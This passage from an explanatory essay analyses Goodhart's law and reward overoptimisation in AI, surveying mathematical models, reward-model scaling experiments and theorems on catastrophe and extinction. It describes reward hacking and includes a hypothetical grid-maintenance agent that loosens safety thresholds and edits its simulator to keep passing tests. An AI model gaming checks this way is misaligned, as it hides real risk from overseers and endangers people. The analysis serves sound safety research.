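The glassworks is an extremal case because output stops tracking profit above 10,000 jars a week. Goodhart's case is closer to a causal one, since the Bank of England's own reform disrupted the demand for money.

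Bostrom's "make us smile" machine best fits the causal mechanism. Smiles normally result from happiness, and the machine produces them without it. Manheim and Garrabrant call one variety of this mechanism metric manipulation, in which someone sets the proxy directly and leaves its usual causes alone, like a teacher who changes pupils' grades. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a wider group of cases, in which a machine tampers with whatever people have marked as the source of value, and are unsure how to classify them. They suggest that these cases could also be extremal, because ordinary actions do not involve tampering but the highest-scoring ones do. That reasonably describes how a machine searching hard for ways to produce smiles would arrive at paralysing people's facial muscles.

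Neither description fully explains why the result is so horrible. Changing grades does not make pupils forget what they have learned, and a machine that only faked smiles would leave people as happy as before. The smile machine's proxy has failed, but the harm comes from the paralysis it uses to produce smiles, just as the harm from the machine that tries to solve the Riemann hypothesis comes from taking over the Earth to do it.

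### An example with numbers

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it. Suppose that every option has a true value, G, and that the proxy measures it with an error, ξ, so the proxy score is M = G + ξ. Suppose also that G and ξ are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

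What is the expected true value of an option that scores 4? The true value and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each supplies half of it. The expected true value is 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal distributions with an average of 0:

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

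Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value for a score of 4 would be 1.

Anyone who takes the score of 4 at face value will probably be disappointed, but the option is still much better than average, and the chance that its true value is below 0 is only about 0.2 per cent. A score of 6 predicts a true value of 3, and a score of 10 predicts 5. Higher scores are also much rarer, with about one option in 430 scoring at least 4 and about one in 90,000 scoring at least 6. In this example, choosing an option with a higher score always raises the expected true value, though that value remains below the score.

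Now suppose that the true value still follows the normal distribution, but the error has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). The error still has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but its distribution has a *heavy tail*, which means that extreme values are much more common. A normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million times, and this one does so about once in 600. The tail follows a *power law*, which means that the chance of exceeding a large number shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of that number.

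| Proxy score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected true value peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls towards 0. An option could score 20 because its true value is very high or because its error is very large. The true value still has a thin tail, so values near 10 almost never occur. Errors near 20 are also rare, but vastly more common than true values near 10. An option that scores 20 therefore has an enormous error, and the score provides almost no information about its true value, which is probably close to average.

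Premise 2 claims that hard optimisation makes things "worse", which could mean worse than gentle optimisation or worse than no optimisation at all. With the heavy-tailed error here, someone who picks the option with a score of 20 over the one with a score of 3 suffers only the first, milder kind of loss. He misses most of what selection could have gained him but ends up no worse off than if he had picked at random. The glassworks owner suffers the more serious kind, because he ends up poorer than he was when he installed the machine.

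A person who knew how the errors were distributed could also avoid the loss by choosing an option that scores about 3. This means replacing the raw score with a *Bayes estimate*, the expected true value given the score and what is known about the errors. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this estimate removes the predictable disappointment in principle. In practice, it is often too hard to calculate, and it is reliable only if its assumptions about the world are right.

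### Which errors do harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general results of this kind. They study how the correlation between the proxy and the true goal changes among the options with the highest proxy scores, such as the top 1 per cent, as that group shrinks. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimising the proxy is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the results to errors that depend on the true goal and classifies cases by what happens to the expected true value. In the benign form, the proxy becomes less and less informative among the top options, but the expected true value still approaches its maximum. In the weak form it levels off below the maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

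| True goal | Error in the proxy | True value as selection gets stricter | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, and less variable than the goal | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Power law | Independent of the goal, with a thinner power-law tail | Keeps rising, and the proxy remains a good guide | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Bounded | Independent of the goal, with an exponential tail | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
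| Bounded | Independent of the goal, with a power-law tail | Rises, then falls back to the average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power-law tail, with large errors mostly where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Same average and variance everywhere, but a thicker tail where the goal is lower | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Researchers use the terms "strong" and "weak" Goodhart's law inconsistently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law strong when the true value rises and then falls back to the average, because the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the same case weak, because the true value does not fall to its minimum.

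The two papers also differ over the sign of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define it as M − G, so a positive error means that the proxy makes an option look better than it is. Majka and El-Mhamdi write G = M + ξ when they set out their model, so a positive error would mean that the option is better than it looks. But their results use M = G + ξ, as does everything here.

In these models, the milder loss occurs when the error is independent of the true goal and has a much thicker upper tail, and selection is strict enough to reach that tail. Independence rules out a worse loss because the error then has the same distribution at every level of the true goal. A better option is therefore at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given threshold, so the options that clear it are, on average, at least as good as the full set.

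Optimising a proxy can push the true goal below its starting point only if the proxy's error depends on the true goal. The proxy must overrate some of the worst options the most, so that a very high score becomes a sign of a bad option. The glassworks meets this condition above 10,000 jars, with no heavy tail or random error.

Dependence between the true value and the proxy's error is not enough to cause harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when both are normally distributed, the true value keeps rising with the proxy however strongly the two are correlated, provided the true value varies more than the error. This condition guarantees that the proxy is positively correlated with the true value to begin with. In their harmful example, surprisingly, the true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So when errors depend on the goal, knowing that they have a heavy tail is not enough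 to predict how bad the outcome will be.

The last case in the table is the most worrying, because ordinary checks would not reveal the problem. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the true goal, so by both measures it is equally accurate everywhere. The only difference is that extreme errors are more common among bad options, and strict selection picks out the options that have them.

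El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how strictly one can select on a proxy before doing harm, assuming power-law errors and a bounded goal. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true goal, selection should be no stricter than taking the top 49 per cent of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and taking the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. By this rule, most real proxies look unsafe for strict selection, but the rule depends heavily on the goal being bounded. In one of their examples, the error is so small that the rule would predict harm starting at about one option in 256. When they gave the goal a power-law tail as well, harm began only at about one in 4 million.

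El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 possible settings for the system, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the setting with the highest proxy score achieved only 986. The example shows that a proxy can correlate well with the true goal overall while its top-ranked setting fails almost completely, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

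### How often it happens in small decision problems

In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues studied how often optimising a proxy first helps and then hurts. They used Markov decision processes, which are artificial problems where an agent chooses actions to move between states and collect rewards. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, one type had a cliff to avoid, and others were branching trees or random networks with up to 512 states.

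For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true goal. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from very close to the true goal to quite unrelated to it. They then optimised each proxy at increasing levels of pressure and recorded how much true reward the agent would collect. In 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points, the true reward ended up below its earlier peak.

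The one-in-five figure is not an estimate of the risk for real systems, because it counts every drop, however small, and depends on which problems the researchers included. Real designers don't pick their proxies at random, which should make failures rarer, but real environments offer far more ways to go wrong than a small grid. The experiment does show that a drop can occur without an elaborate trap or a clever machine, and that it is far from inevitable.

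Karwowski and colleagues explain both facts with geometry. They represent each way of behaving as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward increases.

Suppose a man in a field wants to get as far north as possible, but his instructions are to get as far east-north-east as possible. At first he makes progress in both directions. Then he reaches a long wall that runs from north-west to south-east. He can still get further east-north-east by following the wall south-east, so he does, and from then on he moves further south. If his instructions had been to head north-north-east, which is closer to what he wants, he would have followed the wall north-west and kept getting further north.

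The true reward rises while the agent is free to move in the direction of the proxy, but it may start to fall when the agent reaches a limit on what it can do. A fall is less likely when the proxy is more accurate, and more likely under greater optimisation pressure, because the agent then reaches more limits and at less favourable angles. The researchers also use this geometry to work out when to stop optimising.

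### Reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the same effect in language models in 2022. To test whether a model's answers kept improving as it was trained against a reward model, they scored the answers with a second, fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They treated the gold model's scores as the true goal, because using people instead would have required an enormous number of human judgements.

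The gold model compared pairs of answers and marked which was better. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways and checked the results with the gold model. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to write answers that the proxy scores higher.

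They measured optimisation pressure by how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's usual output. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The gold score R, counted from its starting level, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly it declines later. The best-of-n curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly after its peak and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

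Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they later tried up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score would have kept rising if the errors had been like the normally distributed ones in the numerical example. These results therefore show that either the errors had a different distribution or one of the other mechanisms was at work.

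Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, and it exploited the proxy's errors to nearly the same extent. This counts against the assumption that a more capable system must exploit a faulty objective more severely. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and both models were tiny by today's standards.

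The main limitation, as *The Veto Variable* notes, is that the "ground truth" in this study was itself a reward model. The experiment shows how one model's scores change when a system optimises against an imitation of it, but it can't show how far either model had departed from what people want.

### Later experiments

More recent work has confirmed the general shape of these curves. Developers now often skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, judging quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that over-optimisation persists across all the main methods, and that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback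 slows it, but by less each round.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2022 experiment. It examines how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, a question that Gao and colleagues had not answered cleanly. The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers to each.

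The best attainable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

Aouad and colleagues also derive this pattern from a simple model. Suppose that the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. If people have made M comparisons (M is a number of comparisons here, not a proxy score), the average gain over an unselected answer cannot exceed

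σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. There is a separate limit of σ√(2K), where K is the amount of optimisation measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the smaller of the two limits applies. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by a little under 40 per cent. Optimisation beyond that point has no information left to use.

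This theory explains why improvement stops, but not why the gold score sometimes falls. The construction showing that gains of this order are achievable uses a Bayes estimate as the proxy, and optimising a correct Bayes estimate harder never lowers the expected true value. A fall therefore requires a proxy that misjudges some answers, for example by giving high scores to answers unlike any in its training data. Trained reward models do misjudge answers, so the theory is little reassurance in practice, but it does show that limited information does not necessarily lead to harm.

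Optimising a proxy can also be useless without being harmful. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Training had pushed the surface features as far as the answer length limit allowed. The correlation between the two rewards was often slightly negative, but the paper does not interpret this as a sign of harm.

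### Whether harm is the default

Maier and colleagues think the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that a system can avoid it only if the proxy's error has a thinner tail than the true goal. They consider this unlikely for a system meant to satisfy complex human preferences, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out.

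They accept that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, and that nobody can know which family applies to a real system without a mathematical description of the true goal. Since nobody can measure the tails and show that they are heavy, this uncertainty supports their conclusion no more than its opposite. But much of their case for limiting optimisation needs only the weaker claim that developers can't rely on a proxy being safe to optimise indefinitely, and the uncertainty does support that.

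The problem is easier to analyse when the proxy has a maximum score. Suppose that raters score each outcome from 1 to 7. They can't overrate a very good outcome by much, because the scale stops at 7. The error can be enormous only when an outcome is terrible and a rater still gives it a good score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that if the proxy has no heavy tail, the dangerous errors come almost entirely from outcomes that are very bad by the true goal.

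For a proxy like this, Premise 2 depends on whether some disastrous outcomes still get high scores and whether the machine can find them and bring them about. A system that can only write short answers to exam questions can bring about few such outcomes and one that runs a factory can bring about more, so the same reward model could be harmless in the first and dangerous in the second.

Premise 2 is false as a universal claim, because a proxy with independent, normally distributed errors never makes things worse, however hard it is optimised. But there is good evidence that the premise commonly holds. When language models are optimised against learned rewards, further optimisation repeatedly stops helping at some point, and often starts to make results worse. In most of these experiments, the harm consists of worse answers or a lower score in a small artificial problem.

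## From a worse result to a catastrophe

According to Premise 3, the loss from a faulty objective becomes a catastrophe once the machine is capable enough. A language model that writes worse answers after too much training is little evidence for this. A full-scale experiment would be reckless if the premise is true, so most of the work on it is theoretical. In two mathematical models, severe losses follow from fairly simple set-ups, but both results depend a good deal on the assumptions.

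### What happens to everything the objective leaves out

In his comment about Midas, Stuart Russell said that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this remark into a theorem. The paper models a world with L *attributes*, the separate things that people value, such as clean air, free time or profit. *Utility* is a single number for how much people value a state of the world, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. The machine's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and its score rises whenever one of those J attributes does.

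Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources, so once the machine has used everything available, it can add to one attribute only by taking from another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The machine keeps changing the world until its score is as close as possible to the highest the resources allow.

Theorem 1 says that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out will be at its floor.

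The proof is short. Suppose the world has settled into a state where a neglected attribute, such as clean air, is still above its floor. The machine could give up a little clean air and put the freed resources into an attribute that its objective includes. The resulting state is possible, and it scores higher because the objective includes the gain but not the loss. The machine had therefore not reached its highest-scoring state, so the world would not have settled there.

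The argument holds however small the gain, because the machine will give up the last of the clean air to raise its score by a millionth of a point. Competition for resources also explains how optimising a proxy can leave people worse off than not optimising at all. This happens only if the proxy overrates some of the worst options, and here the highest-scoring states are exactly those in which the machine has stripped resources from everything else.

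Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad, depending on how low the floors are. The theorem also assumes that the objective always rewards more of whatever it mentions, so it does not directly cover an instruction to make ten paperclips. And it assumes that the machine can trade any attribute for any other. A system that only recommends videos can't sacrifice clean air to get more clicks, even if its objective leaves out clean air. Capability matters most here, because a machine that can convert more kinds of things into what its objective rewards puts more of what people value at risk.

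### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective. Utility is the sum of all four attributes, and their squares may total no more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space.

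Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and quality start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. The squares add up to 100, and utility is 16. Suppose also that the machine raises revenue and quality together, lets diversity and well-being fall together, and always uses all the resources.

| State (revenue, quality, diversity, well-being) | Machine's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
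| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first, the designers benefit. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13, so a small loss of diversity allows a large gain in revenue. By the last step, the machine gives up the final 2 points of diversity and well-being to raise its score by only 0.14. No designer would accept that trade, but the machine has no reason under its objective to avoid it.

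Utility ends about 12 per cent below where it started, which is a real loss but hardly a catastrophe. In the example, no incomplete objective of this kind could push utility below 10, the result when the objective mentions only one attribute. If the system had started in a poor state such as (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4, the same faulty objective would have more than tripled utility.

The damage is limited because an attribute at zero uses none of the budget, so the machine can't free up any more by lowering it further. A negative value would use up budget again, since its square is positive.

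### When the loss has no limit

According to Theorem 2 in the same paper, two conditions must hold for a loss to be unlimited, meaning that the machine eventually pushes utility below any given level.

One condition is that the states that are both possible and tolerable form a *compact* set, however low people set the standard for "tolerable". A compact set includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely put it, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

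This condition fails in the following case. Suppose that a couple care only about their total savings, but they tell a machine to maximise the balance of one of their two accounts. If the bank allows unlimited free overdrafts, the machine can keep moving money out of the other account forever. One balance rises without limit and the other falls without limit, but the total never changes. The couple need not lose anything, even though the objective leaves out half of what they care about.

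The couple are safe because a pound is worth the same to them in either account. Most things people value have diminishing returns, or take more and more resources to increase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some technical conditions, the set is compact if the benefit of putting more resources into each attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

The other condition is that at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough. The fall required depends on the objective and on the level of utility in question, so only an attribute with no lower bound makes the loss unlimited.

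The proof extends the one for Theorem 1. For any standard of utility, the set of possible states that meet it is compact, so one of those states has the highest machine score. The machine can raise its score further from that state by taking a little from a neglected attribute and adding to one that its objective includes. The new state scores higher than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set, as does every state with a higher score. A machine that keeps raising its score must therefore eventually fall below the standard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact, there is some incomplete objective that the machine can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

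A two-attribute example shows how a machine can accept a huge loss in one attribute for a tiny gain in another. Suppose that people value x + y, that the machine's objective is x alone, and that the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The world starts at x = 0 and y = 0, where utility is 0. The machine can raise x by lowering y, but never above about 0.693. At y = −10, x is already within 0.00003 of that limit, and utility is about −9.3. At y = −1,000, x is almost unchanged, and utility is about −999.

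Few things in the real world seem able to get worse without limit. Suffering may be one, since there could always be more of it, but a species' decline ends at extinction. Premise 3 doesn't require an unlimited loss. If the machine's objective leaves out the oxygen that people breathe, a fall to zero is enough for a catastrophe. Theorem 1, under which neglected attributes fall to their lowest possible values, is therefore more useful to the argument than the more dramatic Theorem 2. Whether this amounts to a catastrophe depends on which attributes the objective omits and whether the machine can affect them.

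The model also assumes a fixed objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the objective as the world changes.

### A definition of catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) concede that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. They then ask what would make the outcome catastrophic.

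A *consequentialist* objective scores an outcome without regard to how the machine brought it about. A *deontological* objective scores the machine's actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas a machine that imitates people will not do anything that no person knows how to do. But because the objective does not specify a method, the machine could use one that nobody would approve of.

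Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance in a machine. The *contemporary value* is the best average result the machine can achieve if it chooses its behaviour with no information about the world or about what people want. They think of this as the value of the designer's starting point before anyone deploys an AI. The *primordial value* is the best average result if the machine knows the world thoroughly and skilfully pursues an objective that has nothing to do with what people want.

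If an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot's joints, the robot will fall over and lie there. But if a superintelligent robot sets out to maximise an arbitrary score that a random network assigns to camera images, it will do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images. The world it creates to do so may look nothing like the present one.

Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the primordial and contemporary values. This is an unusual use of the word, because the definition does not mention deaths and allows the threshold to equal the contemporary value, in which case any result worse than the starting point would count. Results far worse than the primordial value are also possible, for instance if a machine pursued the opposite of what people want, but the catastrophes here come from indifference to what people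 want.

The definition describes something terrible only if the primordial value is far below the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues assume it is, because they expect the vast majority of outcomes to be close to worthless. Anyone who doubts Premise 3 could reasonably ask for an argument for this assumption.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's wishes that an objective must contain if the machine is to stay above the threshold on average:

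bits ≥ (1/p) × D(T, q)

where

D(T, q) = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))

T is the threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. In the simplest version of the model, where every outcome is either acceptable or not, one can think of q as the share of acceptable outcomes. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as q shrinks. It reflects how much information it takes to pick out an acceptable outcome.

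The quantity p is the probability that a fully informed machine could bring about a particular outcome, for whichever outcome makes that probability highest. The formula includes p because the designers do not know which outcomes will turn out to be possible. They need something like a list of acceptable outcomes, so that the machine can work down it to one it can achieve. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the list needs about a million entries.

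The table shows the minimum for a threshold of 0.5 and a few illustrative values of p and q.

| Value of q | p = 1 | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4 bits | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| One in a billion | 14 bits | 1.7 megabytes | 1.7 gigabytes |
| One in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 0.5 million terabytes | 0.5 billion terabytes |

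When a person chooses the better of two answers, the choice conveys at most one bit. Conveying the half a gigabyte in the top right corner would therefore take about 4 billion choices, over 13,000 times as many as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest experiment. But developers train large language models on many terabytes of text, some of which concerns what people want. Nobody knows how much of that information ends up in the objective.

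Marklund and colleagues have something like the bottom row in mind. They consider a coding agent that writes and runs software for a company. An outcome for this agent is a record of every future request, all the data it receives and everything its code does. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, which would be infeasible.

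This step is weaker than the theorem. Picking out some acceptable record can take far less information than a complete record contains. If one record in a thousand were acceptable, about ten bits would be enough. The estimate in terabytes holds only if acceptable outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be, since hardly any of the ways to arrange the atoms in a city would produce a city. But the theorem assumes this rarity, so it can't establish it.

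### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. If the machine learned that people like a future in which every house has electricity, it could not infer whether they would like the same future with one lamp switched off. Real preferences are much more regular, and training a reward model depends on that regularity.

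Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the machine knows which outcomes people value equally and groups them together. Learning about one outcome then teaches it about the whole group, but still nothing about other groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance that the machine can reach at least one outcome in a group.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much with the coding agent, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all out of reach. Suppose one group contains every future in which the company's software works normally. A capable machine could presumably reach some outcome in a group that broad under almost any circumstances, so p would be close to 1, and the minimum would fall from the value in the table's right-hand column to the value in the left.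 The researchers describe their treatment of groups as an extreme case and leave a fuller one to future work.

The other assumptions are easier to accept, at least as a worst case. One is that the designers fix the objective before the machine learns about its environment. Another is that the machine then learns everything relevant and always finds the best way to pursue the objective. A third, that what people want is independent of what is possible, is questionable, since people tend to want things they have some hope of getting. The result is also an average over many possible worlds and preferences, so a particular objective with too little information could still turn out well by luck.

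Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. This claim is about objectives and does not automatically extend to the systems trained on them. As they acknowledge, developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which no longer explicitly optimises anything. Premise 5 concerns whether the frozen system still behaves as if it were optimising.

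### Danger from competence

In this model, a machine that acts at random is safe. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get a single code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

Suppose instead that the agent is highly capable and that its objective rewards few outages and good results on regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the equipment shuts down to protect itself. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages. It also modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. Both measures improve while the grid drifts towards a catastrophic blackout.

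The designers could forbid this particular trick once they knew about it, much as Bostrom's programmers forbade the machine to touch people's facial muscles. Marklund and colleagues accept that no single bad outcome is inevitable. They think the trouble is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and a more competent machine can reach more of them. (They also prove that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently constrained agent can do better than the starting point even with a poor objective.)

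The same fault can be trivial in one place and disastrous in another. A student's program that edits its own tests only earns an undeserved mark. The fault is worse in the grid example because of what the agent controls, as in Wiener's comparison of a bottle factory with nuclear weapons. Finding the trick takes some skill, but much of the severity arises because people decided to let the agent set safety thresholds. Experiments on language models have not yet isolated the contribution of skill, since the two models that Gao and colleagues compared could only write answers.

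### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Neither mathematical model deals with human extinction, the outcome that many people who make the argument have in mind. Kovarik and colleagues define *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* as the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version because it does not predict how much optimisation would be enough to cause extinction.

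The hypothesis allows for exceptions. A machine whose goal was to switch itself off immediately would not kill anyone, and presumably neither would one whose goal perfectly described human values.

People who state the hypothesis loosely may mean either of two claims:

- For every wrong goal, there is some amount of optimisation that is fatal.
- There is some amount of optimisation that is fatal for every wrong goal.

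The claims differ only in the order of "every" and "some", but they have very different consequences. Every rope has a weight that will snap it. That does not mean one weight will snap every rope, because somebody may always be able to make a stronger one. Both claims are true of a fixed collection of ropes, since a weight that snaps the strongest will snap them all, but a climber choosing a rope wants to know how much that particular rope will hold.

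If the amount of power that makes a wrong goal fatal depends on the goal, developers may be able to stay safe by improving the goal before they make the machine more powerful. This works as long as the goal is always good enough for the machine's current power. If the same amount of power is fatal for every wrong goal, then beyond that point only a perfect goal would be safe.

Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell resembles the claim about each goal separately. In it, every incomplete objective eventually causes a severe loss if a neglected attribute can fall far enough, but the theorem does not establish how soon. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues is closer to the claim about a single fatal amount, since the same machine fails, on average, with every objective that contains too little information. But this machine has perfect knowledge of its environment and makes no mistakes, so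 the theorem does not identify a level of capability that a real machine might reach.

The experiments on reward models favour the view that the limit depends on the objective, at least for the mild harm they measure. Better reward models could be optimised further before results declined, although Aouad and colleagues found that improvement from extra data was discouragingly slow.

For any objective, we would like to know how much optimisation it takes to reach three points: where more stops helping, where people would have been better off with none, and where everyone dies. In the glassworks example, profit peaks at 10,000 jars and falls back to its original level at 16,000, but no number of jars kills everyone. People will have time to notice the problem and respond if the gap between a disappointing result and a fatal one is wide, but they may get no warning if the gap is narrow or the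 machine crosses it quickly.

The weak version of the hypothesis could be true even if AI never endangers anyone, because the amount of optimisation that would be fatal might be out of reach in practice. Kovarik and colleagues therefore describe it as a conservative claim that people sceptical about the risk could accept.

### Why a simple model may not settle the question

Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model simple enough to solve would leave out what the argument for extinction depends on. They compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If someone objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives, a model with a stationary Moon cannot test that objection, however precise it is otherwise.

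They go through the steps of the argument and work out what a model would need in order to test each one.

- The things people care about cannot be basic ingredients of the model. If the machine simply has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm", the model says nothing about how hard it is to specify human values.
- The machine must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment, because the argument says that it would do so for resources.
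- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. In Coast Runners, a boat-racing game that researchers have used to study reward hacking, a player can crash the boat, but nothing in the game corresponds to the end of humanity.
- The machine must have at least one way round any restrictions. The model could include other agents who respond flexibly to what it does, let the machine copy itself, make the restrictions part of the environment that it can alter, or contain possibilities that the designers don't know about.

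Whatever the argument, the people who build the model must also have tried to represent the real problem reasonably accurately. For a rigorous proof, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. They could do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world.

Each of the other requirements makes this last one harder to meet. A perfect simulation of the real world would contain everything the argument mentions, but nobody could solve it. Small grids and simple games are solvable because they leave out most of what the argument mentions.

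By this standard, we can't learn much about extinction from the recommender model. Diversity and well-being are basic quantities in it, nobody tries to restrict the machine, and no combination of values for the four attributes represents everyone dying. The model of Marklund and colleagues is general enough for an outcome to include extinction, but its outcomes are abstract points with values attached, so it does not show how a machine pursuing an ordinary objective would cause extinction.

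Experiments cannot easily settle whether powerful AI would cause extinction, because a direct test would require building it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a proof is not evidence for or against the danger, because one would expect it either way. They also leave room for a more modest approach, in which researchers split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. Theorem 1 could be one of those parts. It shows that a machine will use up whatever its objective ignores if everything competes for the same resources.

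### Whether small errors are disastrous

The argument about a faulty objective usually says that even a slight error would be enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes this. (AI x-risk is existential risk from AI, the risk that it will cause human extinction or something comparably bad.)

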